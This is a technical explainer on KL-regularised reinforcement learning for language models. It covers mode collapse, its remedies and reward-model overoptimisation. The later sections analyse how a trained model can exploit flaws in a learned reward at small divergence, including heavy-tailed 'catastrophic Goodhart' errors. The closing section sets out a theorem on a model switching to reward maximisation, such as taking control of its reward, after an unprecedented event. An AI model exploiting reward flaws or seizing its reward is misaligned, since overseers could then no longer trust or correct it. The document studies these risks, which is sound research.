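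They asked where training with a KL penalty can come to rest. At such a stable point, the probability of each next step is either zero or proportional to

(reference probability) × exp( p/β )

where p is the trained model's chance of completing a valid path after taking that step. This resembles the token-level optimum derived earlier, but with the trained model's average success in place of the soft value. The possibility of zero matters too. A model that has stopped taking a step gets no further evidence about it, so a good option can disappear for good even though the reference model would sometimes have chosen it.

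Suppose the reference model chooses one good step 60% of the time, another good step 35% of the time, and a bad step 5% of the time, and that good steps always lead to success and bad ones never do. At β = 0.5, the trained model chooses a good step 99.3% of the time and keeps the two good steps in their original proportions. Now suppose a weaker reference model chooses the only good step 1% of the time. The same β raises that to just 7%, and β has to fall to 0.1 for the good step to reach 99.6%. Wang and colleagues call the penalty a "double-edged sword" because it keeps an unusual but valid step from either disappearing or becoming common.

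They tested the theory with a very small transformer on a random network of 100 points. They first trained the model on example paths for about a fifth of the pairs of points, then trained it on the same pairs with the reward. Without a penalty, it reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs but eventually gave only one path for each. Its accuracy on new pairs rose at first, then declined as the variety disappeared. A stronger penalty preserved more variety but lowered accuracy on the training pairs and limited improvement on new ones.

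Wang and colleagues think this explains why some researchers find that a KL penalty helps and others find that it hurts. The explanation is plausible, but their experiment supports only part of it. They started every run from the same reference model and varied only the strength of the penalty, so they derived the contrast between a capable reference model and a weak one from the formula without testing it.

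## Why trained models settle on fewer answers than the optimum

At the exact optimum of KL-regularised training, two answers with the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. Trained models often fail to preserve these odds. The small network that Wang and colleagues trained without a penalty ended up with one path for each pair of points, although other paths earned the same reward. Researchers use the term "mode collapse" when a trained model concentrates on a few answers although others are equally acceptable.

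A small β or a biased reward can make the optimum narrow, so that even perfect training would lose variety. In other cases the optimum is broad, but the model can't represent it or the training algorithm doesn't reach it. These problems need different remedies, and they are easy to confuse with the harmless loss of variety that comes from getting more answers right.

### Losing wrong answers and losing right ones

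A model's entropy usually falls when it stops giving wrong answers, which is the purpose of the training. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, separate this from the loss of right answers. If μ is the share of right answers and the reward is yes-or-no, a model's entropy is

H = h(μ) + μ H(right) + (1 − μ) H(wrong)

Here H(right) is the entropy among the right answers, and H(wrong) is the entropy among the wrong ones. The first term, h(μ), is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability μ, and it is at most 0.69 nats.

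In the example with five answers, the reference model has an entropy of 1.57 nats and the filtered model has 1.05, a loss of 0.51 after rounding. This loss comes entirely from dropping answers 4 and 5. H(right) is 1.05 in both models because the valid answers keep their relative odds. A model that always gives answer 2 also loses those 1.05 nats, and this second loss is the one that matters to someone who wants variety.

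The harmless part can be large. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, wrong answers usually had several times as much entropy as right ones. Suppose wrong answers have 300 nats of entropy and right ones have 100. If accuracy rises from 30% to 80% and nothing else changes, total entropy falls from about 241 nats to 141, even though the right answers are as varied as before. A fall in entropy during training therefore does not by itself show mode collapse.

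### How much variety models lose

Measurements on recent models don't all agree, partly because they measure different kinds of variety. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* includes a test in which a small Qwen model learned from a reward model to answer chat requests. The test used two standard algorithms, one of which was GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. After training, the answers varied less in meaning (a score that fell from 0.220 to about 0.193 with both algorithms) but more in wording (a score that rose from 0.413 to 0.497 with GRPO and 0.514 with the other algorithm).

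The loss of variety also depends on the task. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues in which reinforcement learning from human feedback made summaries less varied but made no meaningful difference to variety in instruction following. They also cite 2026 work by Karouzos and colleagues, who found that some model families lost most of their variety while learning from example answers, and others during direct preference optimisation. If the loss comes before reward training, the instruction-tuned reference model already has less variety, and a KL penalty measured from that model can't restore it.

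Skobelev and colleagues tested whether four instruction-tuned models with two to four billion parameters gave less varied answers than people on three large opinion surveys. For each question and demographic group, they calculated the probability that two independent answers from a model would match, and divided it by the same probability for human respondents. A ratio of 2 means the model effectively chooses among half as many answers as people do. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, so their answers were clearly too uniform. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to the human level.

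On programming problems, the comparison used the structure of programs, because two complete programs almost never match exactly. The median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both of Google's Gemma models wrote less varied programs than human programmers did, and both Qwen models wrote more varied ones.

This is good evidence against a general rule that aligned models are too uniform, but it doesn't settle what reward training does, because it compares each model with people and not with its own reference model. The human programs were all accepted solutions, whereas the models' programs only had to be readable as Python, so wrong programs may account for some of the Qwen models' extra variety.

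The study also found that ordinary training on human answers can correct ratios that are too high or too low. With more than about 3,000 survey answers, every model's median ratio stayed within 10% of the human level. Training on fewer answers could make the problem worse. On one survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose to 2.22 before it recovered.

### Small reward gaps and small penalties

The simplest cause of mode collapse is a small β, which magnifies slight differences in reward. At β = 0.01, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by about 22,000. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* describes an even smaller value, 0.001, as common. A learned reward model almost never gives two equally good stories exactly the same score. A gap of 0.1 may be noise, but a model at the optimum would still produce the higher-scoring story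 nearly every time.

The same arithmetic can make a model rarely give an answer that many people prefer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer *a* to answer *b*, and the reference model gives both equally often. A reward model fitted to these choices scores *a* above *b* by log(60/40), or 0.41. At β = 1, the optimum reproduces the raters' split of 60 to 40. At β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, so *a* is about 58 times as common as *b*, and *b* appears less than 2% of the time. This is known as preference collapse. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) credits Xiao and colleagues (2024) with showing that KL-regularised training tends to amplify majority-style responses in this way.

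When good answers differ in both reward and reference probability, only a narrow range of β keeps them all common. In one toy example from the mode-collapse paper, the first good answer had a reward of 0.75 and the second had a reward of 1, but the second was 6.7 times less probable under the reference model. They should be equally probable at β = 0.132, according to the exchange rate derived earlier. The trained policies matched this prediction: the first answer was more probable at β = 0.15, and the second at β = 0.10. At β = 0.05, the optimum gives the second answer 22 times as often as the first.

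RLVR avoids this problem by giving every right answer the same reward, but rare right answers then stay rare. If the reference model writes one correct proof 1,000 times less often than another, that proof remains 1,000 times rarer, however weak the penalty. Measuring the KL divergence in the other direction changes the formula for the optimum, but two answers with the same reward still have the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model.

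Whether this counts as a failure depends on the standard used. Dymetman treats the filtered model as the ideal, and it has this property. The mode-collapse paper instead requires every high-reward answer to have a high probability. By that standard, even the filtered model has collapsed if the reference model strongly favoured one of the right answers.

### When the reward favours probable text

A reward can also favour the answers that the reference model already finds probable. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues argue that this affects the ratings from which reward models learn. They call it typicality bias: of two equally good answers, raters tend to prefer the more predictable one. Leaving out noise, they write the reward as

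r(y) = u(y) + α log π0(y)

where u(y) is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the tilted distribution gives

π*(y) ∝ π0(y)^(1 + α/β) exp( u(y)/β )

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent on the reference probability is 6, whereas it would be 1 without the bias. If two equally good answers start with odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, the optimum raises these odds to the sixth power, giving 11.4 to 1, or about 92 to 8.

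The three valid answers from the earlier example illustrate what happens as β shrinks. The biased-reward columns use α = 0.5 and give each answer's share of all valid answers.

| Valid answer | Filtered model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 15% | 0.7% | about 0 |
| 2 | 44% | 49% | 76% | 99.996% |
| 3 | 36% | 36% | 23% | 0.004% |

With an unbiased yes-or-no reward, a smaller β would bring the optimum closer to the filtered model. Here it brings the optimum closer to the constrained mode, the single most probable valid answer. The reason is visible once the KL penalty is split into its two incentives, as before:

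J(π) = E[ u(y) + (α + β) log π0(y) ] + β H(π)

An ordinary KL penalty gives reference probability and variety the same weight, β. The bias adds α to the weight on probability only. As β shrinks toward zero, the incentive for variety disappears, but the incentive for probability remains because the bias is part of the reward. Among realistic causes of mode collapse, this bias brings training closest to producing the most probable text that meets the constraints.

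The bias can also make the model break the constraint. If a valid answer is worth 1 more than an invalid one and α is 0.5, an extra 2 nats of log-probability cancels that advantage. So if some invalid answer is more than 7.4 times as probable as the most probable valid one, the optimum at a very small β is an invalid answer.

### How strong is the bias?

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured how helpfulness varied with the answers' probability under each of two base models. The estimates were both clearly above zero, at 0.57 ± 0.07 and 0.65 ± 0.07.

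However, equally correct answers can differ in quality. A more predictable answer may also be clearer or better organised, in which case the raters were rewarding a real difference.

The estimates also can't go straight into the formula, because they use the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens, a value of 0.57 per token corresponds to roughly 0.57/200, or 0.003, for the whole answer. At β = 0.1 the exponent is then 1.03, not 6.7. If the log-probabilities of two such answers differ by 20 nats, this would change their odds by an extra factor of only 1.8, compared with about 300 at β = 0.01. The effect is much stronger for short answers, with an exponent of 2.1 for five tokens at β = 0.1. So the bias seems to be real, but it probably explains a large loss of variety only when answers are short or β is very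 small.

The size of this effect is hard to predict for two more reasons. First, the estimates measure typicality with a base model, but the penalty usually uses an instruction-tuned model. The two powers of probability combine into one only if the models are the same. Second, reward models can add preferences that the raters didn't have. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models and found that they favour or penalise text according to how closely it resembles the style of particular language models. A reward model that penalised the reference model's style would work against typicality bias.

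### Getting the variety back with a different prompt

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training, which they call verbalized sampling. The user asks, for example, for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. Zhang and colleagues reason that even a fully collapsed model, which always gives its most probable reply, will give a stereotypical joke when asked for one but a varied set when asked for several with their probabilities.

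In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests for the same total number of texts, and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. More capable models benefited more. In another test, models asked to name a US state kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed states with probabilities instead, the average of ten lists had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from how often the states are named in a large collection of pretraining text.

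These results show that trained models retain much of the variety, but the usual prompts don't bring it out. They provide little evidence about whether typicality bias caused the problem, because asking for several different answers should help whatever the cause.

### When the model can't represent the target

A broad optimum is of little use if the trained model can't represent it. Dymetman shows this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. Of the 27 possible sequences, a check accepts the nine in which the first and last symbols match. The reference model passes this check about 35% of the time.

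The trained model is deliberately built to choose the last symbol using only the middle one, with no access to the first. To reproduce the filtered model, it would have to follow a middle 1 with a 0 in some sequences and a 2 in others, depending on the first symbol. To always pass the check, it can use each middle symbol in only one sequence, so it can cover at most three of the nine valid sequences, such as 000, 111 and 222.

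Such a model has to trade validity against coverage. As β falls, validity counts for more relative to coverage. Dymetman started from the reference model and followed the exact gradient of the KL-regularised objective at several values of β.

| β | Entropy (nats) | Most common sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 18 others |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
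| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats. At the smallest β, the trained model's total variation distance from it was about 0.67, although a model with the same handicap can get within about 0.37. But closer approximations produce more invalid sequences. The handicapped model with the smallest forward KL from the filtered model gives a valid sequence only 39% of the time.

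The handicap alone doesn't explain why the model ended up with one sequence. The model could have produced 000, 111 and 222 in their reference proportions and never failed the check. That mixture would score slightly higher on the objective than 000 alone, because its divergence from the reference model is smaller. Training must therefore not have reached the best handicapped model. Dymetman also tried a model without the handicap, which could represent the filtered model exactly, and it still collapsed when β was small. He attributes the collapse to the steep initial gain from raising validity.

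Modern language models can look back over the whole text, so they don't have this limitation. They may have others, as Kim and colleagues' proof about hard puzzles suggests, but nobody has shown how much these contribute to mode collapse in large models.

The choice of KL direction also matters most for limited models. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes mode collapse to the reverse KL. That can be right for a model that can't match the target, because the reverse KL may then favour a narrow fit. But a model flexible enough to match the target can reach zero divergence from it in both directions, so its collapse has to come from the target itself or from the path training takes towards it.

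### How training can favour the leading answer

Training moves towards its objective in small steps, and these can change the odds between equally good answers. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this for training that maximises average reward without a KL penalty. They consider a model that has one adjustable score for each answer and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. Under exact gradient ascent, the log-odds between answers i and j change at the rate

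p(i) ( r(i) − E[r] ) − p(j) ( r(j) − E[r] )

where p is the current probability. Each answer's reward advantage counts in proportion to how often the model already gives the answer. If two answers have the same above-average reward, the more common one gains on the other. Its lead then makes it gain faster.

In the example with five answers, the three valid answers earn the same reward throughout training. The reference model's average reward is 0.5, so each valid answer has an advantage of 0.5. The signal for answer 2 is 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.11, and the signal for answer 1 is 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05. If we follow the equation forward until 90% of the model's output is valid, answer 2 makes up about 56% of the valid answers, compared with 44% in the filtered model. When 99.9% of the output is valid, its share is over 90%.

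Sinha and colleagues go too far in concluding that maximising average reward makes collapse unavoidable, whatever the optimisation algorithm. Their equation depends on how the update works. Huang and colleagues consider a different ideal step, which maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model. With a yes-or-no reward, this step multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor, so the right answers keep the same relative odds. Real training matches neither ideal exactly, because changing one answer's probability also changes the probabilities of others through shared parameters.

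Random error in training updates can reduce variety even if the updates favour no answer on average. Suppose a model gives each of two right answers half the time, and a noisy update moves the split to 60/40 or 40/60 with equal probability. On average, each answer still has a probability of one half. But the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.67 nats after either update. The next update starts from the uneven split, so the errors can accumulate.

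Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples, under a condition on the shape of the entropy function. To test the prediction, they gave every sample a reward of −1. Entropy still tended to fall over the long run, even though this reward penalises common answers more often and so might be expected to increase variety. In reinforcement learning, methods that reduce the noise, such as subtracting the average reward, slowed the loss of entropy. This supports their explanation, though it doesn't show how much of the total loss comes from noise.

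A KL penalty pushes against these effects, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, but it can be slow to reverse them. In the same simplified model, the penalty changes each answer's reward to r(y) − β log(p(y)/π0(y)), which is higher for an answer that has become too rare. But the gradient still scales with the answer's current probability. If a good answer has fallen to one in a million, the gradient that would restore it is tiny, and a small β makes it smaller. When training relies on samples, the answer may not appear in them at all.

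One experiment in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows how far a trained model can be from the optimum. A Qwen model with three billion parameters had to produce a random number, either 1 or 2, in a set format, with the same reward for either. Across various values of β and random seeds, all but one of the runs with ordinary training ended with the model giving only one number, usually 1, which the reference model had favoured. The optimum would have kept the reference model's odds between the two, so a run that settled on 2 ended up favouring the wrong number. Small reward gaps and typicality bias can't explain these results, because an automatic check scored both numbers equally.

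### What the remedies aim for

Several recent methods try to prevent mode collapse, but they don't all aim for the same distribution. The mode-collapse paper changes the reward with a method called MARA. It picks the most probable good answer as an anchor, z, and gives every other good answer y a reward of

r(z) + β log( π0(z) / π0(y) )

The bonus exactly cancels the reference model's preference for z. In the example with five answers at β = 1, answer 2 is the anchor, answer 1 gets a bonus of 0.79 and answer 3 gets 0.20. With these bonuses, each of the three answers has a probability of 26% at the optimum.

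On the task with two numbers, many runs with MARA produced both numbers about equally often. On the chat requests, a reward model not used in training gave MARA's answers a higher score than GRPO's, 1.45 or 1.60 depending on the KL direction, compared with 1.32. The number of functionally distinct answers also rose, from 3.96 to 4.14 or 4.62. But the measure of variety in meaning stayed at 0.186 or 0.193, below the untrained model's 0.220. In a drug-design task, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules than an established method, 6,834 compared with 6,569, but they were not more structurally varied overall.

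Giving all good answers equal probability is a sensible aim when the answers are two numbers or a limited set of molecules, but it is riskier for free text. If a check covers only the final result of a calculation, a clean solution and the same solution with a paragraph of nonsense in the middle both pass. There are vastly more ways to add nonsense than to leave it out, so a model that gave every passing text the same probability would write mostly nonsense. This problem didn't appear in the published tests, probably because the model learns only from answers it produces during training.

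Sinha and colleagues correct the feedback loop by dividing each reward by the frequency of its outcome. If a model gives outcome A in six of eight samples and outcome B in two, and both earn a reward of 1, the adjusted rewards are 1.33 and 4. In theory, each outcome's probability then becomes proportional to its reward. In a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO settled on one region, while the corrected version covered all four, and its error against the target distribution was about a ninth of GRPO's. In four dimensions the error fell much less, from 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. The method works only when outcomes recur. If all eight samples are different stories, each has a frequency of one in eight, so the adjustment multiplies every reward by eight.

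*Beyond Mode Collapse* adds a second training objective to GRPO. Within each group of sampled answers, it pushes the model's relative probabilities, adjusted for length, towards a distribution that depends only on the rewards. On difficult optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities, this raised a measure of solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9%. The gain is indirect evidence of variety, since a model that explores more options should find better solutions. Like MARA, the method is meant to make equally good samples equally probable, but it can't restore an answer that no longer appears in any group.

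Other methods aim for the filtered model, which keeps the reference odds. Huang and colleagues replace the ordinary KL penalty with a narrower one. Splitting the ordinary penalty by correctness, much like the entropy, shows what the narrower one leaves out:

KL(π ‖ π0) = KL(μ ‖ A) + μ KL(right) + (1 − μ) KL(wrong)

The first part of the KL divergence comes from raising the share of right answers from A to μ, which is the purpose of the training. The other parts measure how far the model has changed the odds among right answers and among wrong ones. The paper's conditional KL penalty keeps only the divergence among right answers. With this penalty and a yes-or-no reward, the optimum at every β above zero is exactly the filtered model, which gives only right answers and keeps the reference model's odds among them. With an ordinary KL penalty, the optimum approaches the filtered model only as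 β goes to zero.

In tests on a small Qwen model, trained on mathematics problems for 20 rounds with each penalty, a conditional penalty with a coefficient of 1 kept right answers about as varied as an ordinary penalty with a coefficient of 0.3. The conditional penalty also gave consistently higher accuracy. It doesn't fully protect the variety of right answers, because updates that suppress wrong answers also affect right ones. It also needs at least two right answers in a group to compare, so it gives no protection on prompts where the model rarely succeeds.

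Kruszewski and colleagues also target the filtered model directly in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. According to Dymetman, a co-author, their measure of distance penalises both invalid answers and wrong proportions among the valid ones, and a setting controls the balance. Near one end of the setting's range, the penalty for invalid answers dominates and training again favours narrow models. Moving away from that end favours coverage, but a model that can't represent the filtered model then has to give more invalid answers. In Dymetman's experiment with 27 sequences, the handicapped model that covered the filtered model best gave valid answers only 39% of the time. If the check is available when the model is in use, invalid answers can be discarded, and it would take about 2.6 attempts on average to get a valid one.

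## What staying close to the reference model does when the reward is wrong

The remedies for mode collapse assume that the reward is correct, but a learned reward model is an estimate fitted to a limited number of human judgements. A language model trained to score higher will also find answers that the reward model overrates. Staying close to the reference model gives some protection, because the reference model would almost never write many of these answers.

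### How the penalty limits a flawed reward

A reward model's scores are most reliable for text like the answers it learned from, which usually come from the reference model or one like it. For text unlike those answers, such as a page that repeats the same compliment forty times, the score is little more than a guess.

Suppose one such text has a reference probability of one in a billion, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 3 points above every other answer. The exact optimum produces it 0.3% of the time at β = 0.2, 33% of the time at β = 0.15, and 99.99% of the time at β = 0.1. The penalty stops working over a narrow range around β = 0.145, which is about where the penalty for always producing this text (β times 20.7 nats) equals the reward advantage of 3.

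A broader guarantee covers many small errors together. If the errors in the reward follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ over the reference model's answers, no model within K nats of the reference can have an average error more than σ√(2K) above the reference's. This limit is 2σ at 2 nats and 4σ at 8 nats. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same inequality to bound how much reward a model can gain within a given divergence.

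Some errors do little harm even under strong optimisation. Suppose the reward is v + x, where v is an answer's true quality and x is an error unrelated to v. The tilting factor exp((v + x)/β) is then exp(v/β) times exp(x/β), so the optimum raises quality exactly as much as a perfect reward would at the same β. The error only adds to the divergence from the reference model. If v and x follow bell curves of equal width, half of any rise in the measured reward is a rise in quality. Quality never falls when the error is unrelated to v, so if it does fall, the two must be related.

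### Best-of-n

Best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers from the reference model, optimises a reward without any training. If no two answers tie, its divergence is easy to calculate. Let u be the share of the reference model's answers that score lower than a given answer. Best-of-n multiplies that answer's probability by n uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log u over its outputs is −1/n, so

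KL = log n + (n − 1) E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Ties make the true value smaller, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is an upper bound in general. In the example with five answers, best-of-16 nearly always returns a valid answer, but its divergence is only 0.69 nats.

Best-of-n can come close to the tilted distribution but does not usually produce it exactly. According to *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), the two match exactly for one shape of reward distribution, in which the share of answers scoring below a given reward grows exponentially with that reward up to a maximum. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest reward possible at each divergence, and best-of-n stayed close to that limit throughout its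 experiments.

### The overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how answer quality changes during optimisation. Asking people to rate answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

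The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gold gain = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n reaches its highest gold gain, 1.25, at 6.25 nats, and the gain falls back to zero at 25 nats. The gain always returns to zero at four times the divergence of the peak under the best-of-n formula, and at about 7.4 times under the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, so its fit beyond n = 1,000 was a prediction. They warn that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near zero, where its slope is infinite.

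Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score fell more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers becoming less like those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy would keep rewarding length after it stopped helping.

Most surprisingly, when they ran reinforcement learning with several values of β, the weight on the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on the divergence the model had reached. A penalty made the model settle at a smaller divergence, but stopping an unpenalised run early would have given the same gold score. At a given divergence, the penalised runs did have a higher proxy score. This fits the theory, since the tilted distribution has the highest possible *proxy* reward for its divergence, but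 not necessarily a higher gold reward.

Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. But Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given divergence, though training may take longer to reach that divergence. Even a penalty that only stops training earlier is useful to developers who can't see the gold score and so don't know when to stop.

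Divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning diverged much further from the reference model than best-of-n did to reach the same gold score, partly because a model can drift in ways that don't affect the reward. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

One remedy is to collect new comparisons of the model's current answers during training and refit the proxy to them. If the total distance d is split into k equal stages, each with a fresh proxy, and a and b stay the same, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of b d log k in gold reward. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction but did not test it.

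### Later tests of the curves

The same shape appears in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit the results well. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length during training changed the trade-off between divergence and quality but did not prevent overoptimisation.

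Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-and-proxy set-up with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They asked how the best attainable gold gain depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. In their theoretical model, where the true rewards of answers are independent draws from a bell curve, the gain grows roughly as

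√( min( log M, K ) )

where K is the divergence allowed. Extra divergence stops helping once K reaches about log M, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to pick out better answers. Ten times as many comparisons would therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats.

In the experiments, M ranged from 600 to 300,000. A curve based on √log M explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in the peak gain, far more than one based on M or √M. The evidence for √log M over log M is weaker, because log M fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy, and slightly better when the labels were noisy.

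The results were nearly the same for best-of-n and for the tilted distribution, which Aouad and colleagues approximated by reweighting 8,192 sampled answers to each of 128 prompts. They did not train a language model on the reward, so they could have missed rare exploits. If every prompt had an exploit that the reference model produced with a probability of one in a billion, the chance of finding any among these roughly one million samples would be about 0.1%. A smooth curve fitted to such samples can't rule out a disaster under stronger optimization.

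### A large exploit at a small divergence

Now suppose a model moves 1% of its output to a text with a reference probability of one in a billion and leaves the relative odds of everything else alone. The divergence is

0.01 × log( 0.01 / 10⁻⁹ ) + 0.99 × log 0.99 ≈ 0.15 nats

If the flawed reward gives this text 100 and other answers average 0, producing it 1% of the time raises the average reward by 1. Using the same 0.15 nats of divergence to favor better ordinary answers would raise it by only about 0.55, if their rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Even a very tight limit on KL divergence can therefore leave the exploit as the best option, because the divergence is an average and the other 99% of the output contributes almost nothing to it.

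With a fixed penalty instead of a limit on the divergence, the model produces only the exploit unless β is above about 4.8. Adjusting β to hold the divergence at 8 nats, as Ziegler and colleagues sometimes did, would not prevent the exploit either.

Best-of-n has a larger divergence in this example but is much safer, because it can't make any text more than n times as probable as before. With n = 1,000, the divergence can reach 5.9 nats, but the exploit appears at most once in a million answers.

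### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, generalize this kind of example in a theorem about heavy-tailed rewards. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Very large rewards are then rare, but not so rare that making them more likely incurs a large KL penalty.

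Moving a share 1/t of the output to answers with rewards above t raises the average reward by at least about 1, whatever t is. The table gives the resulting divergence from the reference model for two ways the probability of a reward above t might fall as t grows.

| t | Share of output moved | KL if the probability is 1/t³ | KL if the probability is e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
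| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Using rarer and more extreme exploits reduces the divergence towards zero with the heavy tail, but does not reduce it with the exponential tail in the last column. Moving a share of 5/t or 500/t would raise the average reward by more, and with the heavy tail the divergence would still fall towards zero as t grew. So with a heavy tail, for any target reward and any positive divergence, however small, some model reaches that reward within that divergence.

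The theorem needs no assumption about how the errors relate to true quality. If true quality is light-tailed, its average can barely change at such a small divergence, so almost all of the gain in reward comes from error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic, but they prove only that the model may be no better than the reference model, not that it must be worse.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to language models, because only finitely many texts fit into a model's context, so rewards always have a maximum and can't be strictly heavy-tailed. It is relevant in practice only if rewards behave as if they were heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach. The theorem also shows only that bad models with high rewards exist, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training might find a different high-reward model. They also acknowledge that a bounded reward avoids the problem.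 For example, if a yes-or-no check scores 0 or 1, moving 1% of the output to an exploit can raise the average score by at most 0.01.

They looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. On random strings of tokens, the scores of a model with 1.4 billion parameters roughly followed a bell curve. The scores of the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, were ambiguous on random strings but close to a bell curve on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. They also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best sequence had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model, so using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from that model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

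This is reassuring about the particular failure in the theorem, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and both reward models are now old. Gibberish is also the easiest kind of exploit for a KL penalty to exclude. A fluent, flattering answer with the same inflated score would incur a much smaller penalty.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that quality keeps rising as β falls if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. They also give an example of how this can fail without independence. Suppose quality follows a standard bell curve, and the reward is exact except for answers of middling quality, between −1 and 1, where it has a large random error. The highest rewards then go mostly to middling answers with large positive errors. As selection favors ever higher rewards, average quality approaches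 a limit, which is 0 according to the paper but appears to be 1. Since Gao and colleagues observed a fall in quality and the open reward models look light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues suspect that this general kind of dependence is the more likely cause.

### When the reference model only imitates someone trustworthy

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the reference model's uncertainty creates a second weakness, besides the faulty reward. The penalty measures distance from the reference model, which only imitates humans, so a trained model can stay close to the reference model and still be very far from how humans behave. It may then do things humans would not do, which is what people rely on the reference model to prevent.

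Suppose a careful person would never take a certain action. An imitator with limited data can't rule it out, so it gives the action a probability of one in 1,000. A trained model that also takes the action one time in 1,000 has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

Their main theorem shows how a capable model could make this far worse. It concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument has four steps:

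1. Take any program that predicts the humans well, and add an instruction to switch to maximising reward after some event that has never happened before.
2. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the addition is short. An extra 20 bits of program lowers the weight by a factor of about a million.
3. No past data can count against the modified program, because its predictions have been identical so far.
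4. When the event finally happens, the imitator therefore still gives the switch a probability of roughly one in a million, and a trained model can adopt it for about 14 nats.

The model incurs this divergence only once, when it switches behaviour. After that, the imitator assigns a high probability to the new behaviour continuing, so thousands of further actions add little. More training data also helps surprisingly little, because it covers only the simplest unprecedented events, and other simple ones keep occurring. If the highest rewards come from something harmful, such as taking control of the reward itself, only a tight limit on the total divergence would exclude it.

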